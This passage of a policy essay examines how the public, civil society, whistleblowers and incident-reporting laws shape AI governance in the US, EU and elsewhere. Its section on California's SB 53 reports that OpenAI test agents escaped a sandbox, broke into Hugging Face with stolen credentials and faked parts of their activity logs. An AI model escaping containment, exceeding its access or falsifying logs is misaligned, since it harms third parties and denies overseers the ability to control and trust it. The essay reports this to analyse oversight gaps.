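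Some researchers would go further and use AI to simulate the citizens themselves. Contributors to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* criticise this as a substitute for real participation, and Tang likewise wants AI to assist good human assemblies, not replace them with simulated conversations. A simulation would be fast and could be used without disclosing confidential information. But it could only predict what people would say, and anyone whose views it got wrong would have no chance to object.

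The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* argues that researchers pay too much attention to random selection and deliberation, and too little to the lasting groups through which people act together. This criticism applies even to a well-run assembly of real people, because the assembly disbands while the company or ministry that received its recommendations carries on. Members of the French climate convention formed an association, Les 150, to press for their proposals, but by then they were one of many campaign groups trying to influence the government.

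## Incident reports and whistleblowers

Much of what a regulator or a citizens' assembly would want to know about an AI company happens inside the company. Outsiders may learn of it from an employee who speaks out or from an incident report, a notice to an authority or the public that an AI system has caused harm or nearly done so.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers both want more reporting, but usually of different events. Safety researchers tend to propose that developers confidentially report a few severe events to a government body, while ethics researchers tend to propose that people publicly report the many ordinary harms they have suffered. California and New York have so far followed the safety model. California's law did not produce a report when OpenAI's agents attacked another company in 2026.

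### One incident under California's law

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. It switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment connected to the outside only through a service for fetching software. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved between machines until they reached one with internet access. They then used stolen credentials to break into the platform Hugging Face, reasoning that it might hold the answers to their test. METR later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

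Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible.

SB 53, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to report "critical safety incidents". There are four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
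- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, such as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.

Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so only the deception criterion could apply. To meet it, the deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

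KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, read the exclusion more narrowly. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to find out whether agents would deceive the company and attack a real target. In July, when Arnold and Llerena were writing, they could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The faked logs METR reported in late August suggest that the agents did.

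Arnold and Llerena thought the condition about catastrophic risk would be the hardest to meet, because the attack came nowhere near causing mass injury. There is a reasonable argument that the attack did meet it, since SB 53 lists unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control among the possible routes to catastrophe, and the agents had done both. But a company that has to settle this question before reporting can easily decide not to report. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reports are supposed to produce the information needed to judge an event, so the law should not require that information before a report is made.

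California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". METR had not yet published its findings about the logs.

If the attack had qualified, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovering it to tell the office. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The office's form must ask for the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, but need not ask for anything else. Officials must review each company's report, but SB 53 does not require them to investigate. The public cannot request a copy, because the law exempts these reports from California's public records act. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of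 at most $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold.

The public instead learned about the attack from Hugging Face, OpenAI and the investigators OpenAI let in. METR and Redwood Research could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had detected irregularities in May, and they agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response. California later subpoenaed OpenAI (Abdullahi, 2026, *California Subpoenas OpenAI Over AI Cybersecurity Risks*). A subpoena can obtain far more information than SB 53's short form, but officials must first know that an incident occurred. Mission Local notes that OpenAI was connected to an earlier incident, in which agents had hijacked a German website, only through reporting by Reuters.

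### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses California's definition, so it probably wouldn't have covered the attack either, but it shortens the deadline to 72 hours. It also lets officials write rules requiring more information after an incident. According to the Illinois Senate Democrats, Illinois passed a similar law in 2026 with the same 72-hour limit.

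The EU AI Act imposes two separate duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as those that decide benefit claims. Article 55 applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's code of practice (2025) sets out what its signatories, which include OpenAI, will report under Article 55.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU, high-risk systems | EU code, most capable models |
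|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | The same, if the model is developed or operates in New York | The system's provider | The model's developer |
| What counts | The four kinds above | The same four | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; disrupted infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches |
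| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days |
| Urgent cases | 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 10 days for a death, 2 for infrastructure | 10 days for a death, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 2 for infrastructure |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | National market surveillance authority | EU AI Office |
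| Publication | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Yearly anonymised summary from 2028 | No duty to publish reports | No duty to publish reports |
| Did it cover the attack? | The state said no | Not yet in force, but probably not | No | Probably |

Under the code, a cyberattack counts as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would have had to report the incident within five days, provide updates at least every four weeks, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report would have had to explain the root cause and describe any connected pattern of near misses. Because at least one of the models was unreleased, OpenAI could have objected that the AI Act does not apply to testing before a model reaches the market. This is a serious gap, because companies often test their most capable models with fewer safeguards than they use in public products.

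The duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems may be delayed. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, listed incident reporting among the rules that the Digital Omnibus would delay. Another law firm, SRD Rechtsanwälte, points out in *Digital Omnibus AI* that the delay formally covers only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 73, which contains the reporting duty, is in a different chapter. But the delayed sections include the rules on which systems count as high-risk, so Article 73 will probably have little effect until they apply.

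### When the harm is ordinary

Neither American law would require anyone to report the hypothetical welfare office's 2,000 wrongful refusals a year, because the refusals fit none of the four kinds of incident.

In the EU, the supplier would have to report refusals that breached laws protecting fundamental rights. A much higher error rate for one ethnic group would probably qualify, while scattered mistakes might not. The supplier would then have to investigate, and would have to tell the authority before changing the system in a way that might spoil the evidence. The authority would have seven days to take appropriate measures, and would have to inform public bodies that protect fundamental rights. If the system ran on a frontier model whose developer had signed the code, the developer might also have to report the breach to the AI Office.

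This comes much closer to what ethics researchers want, but claimants have no part in the procedure. The supplier may also be unaware of the refusals unless the welfare office reports them.

Anyone can submit an incident to the AI Incident Database, an open database that began in 2020 and had recorded more than 1,000 incidents by 2025. Its editors review submissions and publish them without asking permission from the company involved. One entry covers MiDAS, Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud, and an official thinking of buying a similar system can read it for free.

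But MiDAS made its false accusations years before the database existed. The editors also normally rely on published articles, so a claimant whose case no journalist has covered may have little to submit. The OECD's incidents monitor draws on the news too, so although these databases are open to everyone in principle, they mostly record harms that have already attracted attention.

Some ethics researchers therefore want to hear from affected people directly. In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini recommended standard ways to report harm and respond to it. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, has collected travellers' accounts of face scans at American airports.

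Suppose 100 of the 2,000 wrongly refused claimants submitted reports, and 40 of those reports came from disabled people, who make up 15 per cent of all claimants. Officials would have good reason to check the files for discrimination. The reports would not prove discrimination, because a disability charity might have helped its members submit them. They also could not show the overall error rate, since nobody would know how many wrongly refused claimants had not reported their cases.

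Nobody has to respond to a database entry. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is a stronger model because it has forwarded people's complaints to banks for a response and published many of them. A public body could do the same for complaints about AI, but it would need enough staff to check for false or duplicate reports.

### Proposals for wider reporting

Safety researchers have also begun to call for companies to report more than a few severe events. Arnold and Llerena want companies to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt, as well as unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and security failures. They also want officials to be able to demand details, such as how hard the sandbox was to escape and how long OpenAI took to detect the attack.

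Wider rules could produce many more reports. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* cites one account of tens of thousands of incidents at frontier companies. A state office could not investigate them all. Arnold and Llerena suggest quick notices for the most severe events and periodic reports, which companies could combine and anonymise, for many others.

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that New York should extend incident reporting beyond developers and compute thresholds. University of Toronto researchers showed in June that publicly available models running on ordinary devices could power a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to another. The developer of an open model cannot see what people do with their copies, so Matias and Zhang want reports from others in the supply chain too. They would judge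 risk by a system's autonomy, its tools and where people use it. Such criteria could cover both a small hacking agent and a welfare system, so this is one of the better opportunities for the AI safety and AI ethics communities to support the same rule.

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, concluded that California had to ensure the government received enough information about serious incidents. A bill in Congress from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy would require AI companies to report safety incidents, as would a plan from California Governor Gavin Newsom, according to Kornbluh's *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026).

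### Publishing without helping attackers

Publishing a full account of the Hugging Face attack on the first day could have shown criminals how to exploit the same flaw elsewhere. Security researchers usually wait before publishing such information. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. An AI authority could announce an attack at once, warn other exposed companies privately, and publish the method after those companies had repaired their systems.

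Some details remain dangerous however long an authority waits to publish them. If a model explained how to make a virus more contagious, for example, fixing the model would not make that explanation safe to publish. The authority could withhold the method permanently but still report which model's safeguards had failed and how long the developer took to notice. Reports of wrongly refused claims seldom need such secrecy. The authority would mainly need to protect claimants' personal information, although details of a fraud-detection system might also help people cheat it.

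Arnold and Llerena support keeping trade secrets confidential but also see practical value in publicity. After OpenAI described the attack, outside experts and employees of rival companies asked many of the questions that officials would need to answer.

California's planned summaries will probably contain little that such experts can use. The Office of Emergency Services must remove companies' names, combine the incidents and leave out anything that could compromise trade secrets or security. The office decided that the Hugging Face attack did not qualify, so the first summary need not mention it. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel had interpreted *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which SB 53 cites, as allowing for a public registry like those in aviation and medicine.

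Since 1976 NASA has collected pilots' reports of mistakes and near misses, removed identifying details and published many of the accounts. Pilots who promptly report an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty. This encourages honesty, but anonymity would be harder to preserve in AI because there are only a handful of frontier developers. For serious incidents, officials would often have to choose between identifying the company and publishing very little.

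### Employees who speak up

When a company chooses not to report an incident, an employee may be the only source. Ethics researchers learned the risks of speaking up early. In 2020 Google told Timnit Gebru to withdraw the paper *Stochastic Parrots* or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru set conditions for doing so and left in December. Google said she had resigned, while Gebru said the company had fired her. Two months later Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led the ethics team and had searched old emails for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said Mitchell had moved confidential files outside the company.

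Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but the paper described the risks of a legal product. Safety researchers faced the same problem in 2024, when it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped those terms after a public outcry. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to allow criticism about risks, to create an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

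SB 53 gives some employees part of what the letter asked for. Its whistleblower rules cover "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They may report either a violation of the law's rules for developers or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. To report a danger, an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that it exists, even if no law has been broken.

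The employee may go to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update the employee monthly and their directors quarterly, unless the complaint concerns a director. An employee who sues must show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

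An OpenAI safety engineer who had noticed the irregular activity in May could have used these channels. But the state later decided that the attack itself was not a critical safety incident, so the engineer could reasonably have worried that a court would not consider the danger substantial enough. SB 53 would not have protected the engineer for warning Hugging Face or a journalist. A contractor, or an engineer with no responsibility for such risks, would have had to rely on other laws. So would an employee who discovered that a model discriminated against benefits claimants. California's general whistleblower law could protect that employee for reporting suspected illegal discrimination, but probably not for reporting a harm that no law forbids.

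Protection elsewhere is uneven. New York dropped whistleblower protections from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois protects covered employees who disclose violations of its law and requires an anonymous internal reporting channel, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect contractors as well as employees, and would cover reports of serious dangers to public safety even when no law has been broken. In Britain, a 1998 law protects workers who report a danger to someone's health or safety, whether or not anyone has broken the law.

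The EU code covers more people than SB 53. Companies that sign it promise not to retaliate against anyone, which could include a contractor, who learned of a systemic risk through work for them and reports it to the authorities. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act or if the danger is imminent, much as the 2024 letter had asked. Reporting to the authorities before going public makes sense for a hacking method, because an authority should see it before criminals do. It works less well for research like Gebru's, because an employee who has found no breach of law may have no authority to report to.

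## Public consultations and seats for civil society

People outside AI companies can also try to influence the rules before officials adopt them. Governments mainly allow this through open calls for comments, which anyone can answer, and reserved seats on bodies that advise officials or draft the rules.

Officials' duty to respond depends on how the public takes part. When a US agency proposes a binding rule, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally requires it to publish the draft and invite comments. A court can strike down the final rule if the agency ignored a significant objection, so the agency has to answer such objections but need not agree with them. Officials who invite comments on a report or a strategy don't have this duty. A civil-society representative with a seat on an advisory body can hear what companies tell officials and reply, often over several years. But the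 law that creates the seat usually requires officials only to ask for advice, not to follow it or explain why they rejected it.

### What three governments did with comments

Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, examined one AI consultation in each of three countries that publish the comments they receive. They sorted respondents by self-description, then checked how each government advertised the consultation, what background material it supplied and whether it showed that it had used the comments.

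| | Australia, 2023 | Colombia, 2024 | United States, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Responsible AI | A draft roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI | Open model weights |
| Time to comment | Two months | Nine days | Five weeks |
| Comments | 510 | 73 | 326 |
| People per comment, roughly | 52,000 | 700,000 | 1 million |
| Largest group | Individuals, 36% of published comments | Academics, 57.5% | Individuals, 74% |
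| Comments from civil-society organisations | 65 | 3 | 17 |

All three governments publicised their calls for comment mainly through official channels. Colombia's science ministry did not attach the draft roadmap to its announcement, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. The American agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Australia made more effort, holding roundtables and an online meeting for 345 people. Its consultation also coincided with an official report on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients, and that timing may have made more people want to comment.

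Aaronson and Moreno concluded that none of the three governments had changed its policy in response to public comments. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the comment period closed and kept the draft's structure and content, although the ministry told the researchers that it had used the comments. Australia came closest to responding. It published an account of what people had said and set up a temporary expert group, which some commenters had asked for.

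The study's evidence that governments failed to explain their decisions is stronger than its evidence that comments had no influence. In the United States, for example, many anonymous commenters favoured open models, and the NTIA then advised against restricting such models for now. The agency may have listened to the commenters or reached the same view independently, but its report did not show how comments had affected its advice. This uncertainty probably discourages people from taking part. In an OECD survey that Aaronson and Moreno cite, only 32 per cent of people thought their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation.

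The small number of comments matters less in a consultation than it would in a vote. Officials could learn more from one disability charity with good records of wrongly refused claims than from 1,000 identical letters. But the charity has to know about the consultation and have time to respond.

The European Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027 on a template for fundamental rights impact assessments, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Organisations that must make these assessments will have to use the template, so it could affect people like the claimants at the invented welfare office. The template follows Article 27 of the AI Act, which does not require organisations to consult anyone, but claimants' groups could still ask for the template to include a question about whom the organisation consulted.

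### Drafting the EU code of practice

Thirteen independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models in an open process, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to Digital Policy Alert. The code is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act. Safety researchers were prominent among the experts. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned of catastrophic risk, chaired one working group, and Markus Anderljung, who led the 2023 licensing proposal, was vice-chair of another.

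The companies whose models the code would cover attended separate workshops with the chairs. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl, describes how some 350 other organisations took part. They submitted questions through a website before each meeting and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. They could not unmute themselves or use the chat. Sources told the investigators that the AI Office never sent them minutes of the company workshops, despite committing to do so. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, when officials said only minor changes were still possible.

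Google complained that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some civil-society groups praised the process as inclusive but found its pace and the technical knowledge it required to be barriers. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, June 2025) says that the Commission again gave a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end.

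The consultants who helped run the process also had ties to the industry. They prepared meetings and, according to the investigators' sources, reviewed or summarised written comments. One of the firms, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award while it was working on the code. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl planned to complain to the European Ombudsman about conflicts of interest. A professor of public management they consulted said that such ties were not automatically a conflict but could be a problem for democracy.

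The ethics community's main loss was that the third draft made it optional for companies to assess the risk of "large-scale, illegal discrimination". Google and Microsoft had asked for this change in identical wording. The final code, published in July 2025, requires companies to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. This list is close to what many safety researchers wanted.

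The matching requests don't prove that lobbying caused the change. The AI Act defines systemic risks as ones specific to the most capable models, and the drafters could have decided that discrimination by much simpler systems did not fit that definition. But companies had leverage that a seat cannot provide, because the code would have been of little use if they had all refused to sign it, as Meta did. When Reporters Without Borders walked out of the drafting in protest, the Commission could carry on without the group. One civil-society representative who stayed feared giving the process a "rubber stamp", but also that the minimum standards would fall further if groups like theirs left.

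### The EU's advisory forum and scientific panel

The AI Act also created two permanent advisory bodies, and the Commission appointed both on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

| | Advisory forum | Scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 174, from industry, academia and civil society | 60 experts, appointed in a personal capacity |
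| Leaders | Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, and Catarina Nunes Santos of the analytics company Starkdata | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, chair, and Nicolas Moës, vice-chair |
| Main powers | Gives opinions when the Commission or member states' representatives ask | Alerts the AI Office to systemic risks and advises on testing and classifying models |
| Work by the end of November 2026 | Elected its chairs, adopted rules and discussed AI companions and agents | Contributed questions for the AI Office to put to OpenAI and Anthropic |

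The forum started late. The call for members closed in September 2025, but by the following April the Commission had still not announced its members. Thirty organisations and five researchers complained in a letter published by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2026). Most of the organisations work on rights, including Amnesty International, the European Disability Forum and the European Network Against Racism. The signatories pointed out that without the forum, officials discussed the rules mainly among themselves, and outsiders needed contacts in Brussels to contribute. The forum first met in June, too late to advise on the Digital Omnibus, which delayed many of the Act's duties.

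Article 67 requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) counts 36 members from registered non-profits, about a fifth of the total. Rights groups are therefore a minority even in the body meant to include them, though this figure alone does not show a breach of Article 67, because academics also count as non-commercial. ECNL, which has a seat, coordinated the rights groups' proposals for the forum's rules. The groups also have an ally in Lázaro Cabrera, who works on fundamental rights and represents the non-commercial members.

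The Commission must consult the advisory forum, among others, before asking for technical standards or drafting its own specifications, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026). On other subjects, the Act provides for the forum's opinions only on request, so the Commission could avoid an unwelcome opinion by not asking for it.

Safety researchers have a much stronger position on the scientific panel. The European Commission's list of members includes Bengio and Anderljung, as well as Miles Brundage, who works on auditing frontier models, and Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research. The panel also includes scholars closer to the ethics community, such as the philosopher Judith Simon. Hobbhahn's seat could create a conflict of interest, since OpenAI has let Apollo evaluate its models and the panel advises the authority that supervises OpenAI. The Commission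 publishes members' declarations of interest, so outsiders can at least check for such ties.

The panel quickly became involved in enforcement. On 9 October it held a special meeting about models that had escaped their developers' control. It then helped write the questions described in the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic to list every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU had been affected, and explain what they had changed since. The panel can also send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, but the Commission decides whether to act on it.

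In November, AI Office staff told members of the forum about this enforcement work. At the same meeting, European Commission officials asked the members to discuss AI companions or AI agents, according to *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Parents' groups and unions may know things about these subjects that a specialist in model testing does not.

Safety groups have also lobbied outside formal channels. In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged EU leaders to use the full range of enforcement powers, including fines and removing models from the market. They also asked the EU to do its own checks of companies' claims about computing power and test results.

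### From Bletchley to the Paris Call

International summits on AI have no permanent members, so the host government decides who can take part. Before the first summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, more than 100 organisations and individuals signed a letter protesting that it had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. Britain's Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data coordinated the letter.

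The British government had invited some civil-society groups, including the Future of Life Institute and the AI Now Institute, so both the AI safety and AI ethics communities had seats. Most groups that represent large numbers of people, such as unions, had none. Appraise's *AI Safety* (2024), by specialists in policy communications, partly blames logistics, because governments can't easily pick a few representatives from thousands of very different organisations. It adds that UN climate negotiations show broader participation is possible.

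The governments at the Bletchley summit gave safety researchers a lasting role by backing an international scientific report on AI safety, led by Yoshua Bengio. The summit produced no comparable role for unions or rights groups.

India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first AI summit in the series to take place in the global South. Its organisers chose the broad themes of people, planet and progress, and opened much of the event to the public. Civil-society groups could hold sessions and meet officials, which was a clear improvement on Bletchley. But only governments and international organisations could endorse the closing declaration, which was not binding.

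In November 2026 the signatories of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security were again governments and companies. Six countries signed, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. A safety group said the agreement lacked teeth, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. Like the White House Accord, the Paris Call relies on companies to keep voluntary promises.

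### Who could speak at the United Nations

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance through resolution A/RES/79/325. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by the China-based World Internet Conference, presents both as steps towards a global system centred on the UN. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who now chairs the EU's panel, co-led the programme behind the report.

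The UN panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposed them after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over American opposition. They include Bengio, who also sits on the EU panel, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist known for work on disinformation. The panel summarises evidence for governments but does not tell them what to do.

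The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Companies, researchers and civil-society groups could join its discussions alongside governments, and supporters of the Citizens' Track held events around it. Only governments can negotiate, however. After the second Dialogue, in 2027, their representatives are due to try to agree on common priorities, using other participants' contributions as background. A group that can afford to send someone to Geneva may persuade a sympathetic delegation to raise its point, but it cannot vote or block an agreement.

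Finland and Norway, with the support of 20 other countries and the EU, have proposed an international organisation to monitor AI safety, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The proposal fits the safety community's concern with incidents that cross borders.

### The price of a seat on a standards committee

Some of the most important decisions about AI in Europe will be made in technical standards, where they are least visible. The AI Act requires, in general terms, that a high-risk system be accurate and that its maker deal with bias. A harmonised standard turns these requirements into procedures and measurements, and companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the law. For the invented welfare office, a standard could determine how the supplier measures wrongful refusals and whether it must report them separately for disabled claimants.

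Two private European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing these standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. In January 2025 only 9 per cent of its members came from civil society, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025). Large companies can keep teams of experts on such committees, while charities, small firms and academics struggle to contribute steadily, as *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) explains.

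Even reading the rules can be expensive. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) reports that buying the 14 AI standards the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had published by the summer of 2022 cost about $2,500. The EU's highest court has since ruled that the public should have free access to harmonised standards, and ISO and its partner body responded with a legal challenge.

Staff time costs far more than travel. Suppose a disability charity with five employees and an annual budget of €350,000 assigns one of them to a committee for half of each week. If that employee costs €70,000 a year, the charity will spend €35,000, a tenth of its annual budget, before paying for travel. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a company with hundreds of policy and engineering staff can attend every meeting while a charity has to choose which ones to attend.

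The EU pays for some groups, including representatives of consumers and trade unions, to take part in setting AI standards. They can comment on drafts, but only national standards bodies vote. The European Trade Union Confederation publishes the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) to help others follow the work, but because the drafts are confidential, it has to refer readers who want details to their national standards body.

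Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, about the secrecy and the dominance of large companies. Anjinho opened an inquiry in September 2025. In her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that courts treat harmonised standards as part of EU law, yet the Commission had said it was not responsible for how the standards bodies produced them. The Commission had also said that it could not share minutes widely because of copyright and personal data, and that civil society had sent an exceptionally high number of experts. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) closed the case on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration. The finding covers the Commission's administrative duties and does not settle whether companies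 should have so much influence over rules that affect people's rights.

The AI safety paper *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that formal standards bodies are too slow for frontier AI and that government safety institutes should contribute their expertise. A public institute would be a useful counterweight to company engineers on subjects such as testing for dangerous capabilities, but it would lack first-hand knowledge of what happens to a disabled claimant after a wrongful refusal.

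### Who pays for civil society

The cost of a committee seat is one part of a wider imbalance in money and staff. The technology industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, according to a 2025 count by LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory. During the drafting of the code of practice, someone at a non-profit told the same two organisations that large technology companies had more policy staff than all the civil-society groups combined. Many of those groups had only one or two people to follow the whole process. If a document arrives a month late, or a forum starts nine months late, they may have run out of money for the work.

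Safety groups have fewer resources than industry, but some have very large donors. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given hundreds of millions of dollars for work on AI risk. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Such funding lets safety organisations hire researchers who can spend years on one subject, which helps to explain why governments so often find qualified candidates among their staff.

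Some of that money also benefits other groups. The Future of Life Institute runs a free website and newsletter about the AI Act, which a small rights organisation can use instead of paying someone to track every meeting. But a few donors can determine which risks get the most expert attention, and one of them, Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

Foundations also support rights groups. In October 2025, ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced Humanity AI, a $500 million programme over five years to make AI serve people's interests. But the foundations plan to spread the money across fields such as education, culture and work, and the programme does not guarantee support for a European disability charity. In their April letter, the rights groups described their funding as constrained and uncertain.

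### Small expert bodies or broad membership

Small expert bodies suit the priorities of many safety researchers, because specialists can meet quickly after an incident, understand technical evidence and see material that would help attackers if it leaked. Ethics researchers and rights groups tend to argue for broader membership, because people who deal with discrimination or unsafe work notice harms that specialists miss. They also argue that people who live under a rule have a claim to help write it.

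The EU's scientific panel supports the argument about competence. Its members knew what to ask about models that had breached containment, and they have signed confidentiality declarations. The panel is weaker evidence about speed, because the Commission appointed it on the same day as the forum, then gave the panel urgent work and the forum general topics. The Commission, rather than disagreement among 174 people, caused the delay in setting up the forum. JTC 21 consists largely of experts and has few civil-society members, yet it missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025.

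Confidentiality is harder to justify for draft standards than for the panel's work. CEN and CENELEC could publish a draft rule on measuring bias without helping an attacker, although they might lose some income from selling the finished standards.

Broad membership has not given affected people much power either. Companies can fill a large forum as easily as charities can, and a government can admit thousands of people to a summit without letting them change its conclusions. The Commission also chose the forum's members itself rather than letting affected people choose them.

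Dividing the work between the scientific panel and the forum would suit both arguments better than enlarging the panel until it represented everyone. The panel could examine confidential evidence about frontier models, while the forum advised on which harms the AI Office should investigate. For its advice to matter, the forum would need the right to raise a subject without an invitation, and the Commission would have to publish a reasoned reply. US agencies already have a similar duty to answer significant objections when they make binding rules. Such a duty would still favour groups that can afford to write detailed objections, unless the EU also paid other groups for their time.

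## Elections, campaigns and the fight over state law

Groups that fail to influence AI policy through public comments and committee seats can take their case to legislators and voters. In the United States they have focused mainly on state law, because Congress has passed no general law on AI. AI safety and AI ethics groups often supported the same state bills between 2024 and 2026, but they stood to lose different things when the federal government tried to override the states.

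### California's vetoed bill

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. By June the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). Before training such a model, developers would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. From 2028, developers would also have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor.

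A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have accredited the auditors under a five-member board. The committee added the board partly to ensure public participation, but reserved three of its seats for the open-source community, the AI industry and academia. Legislative leaders could have given the other two to anyone, and no seat was reserved for workers or affected people.

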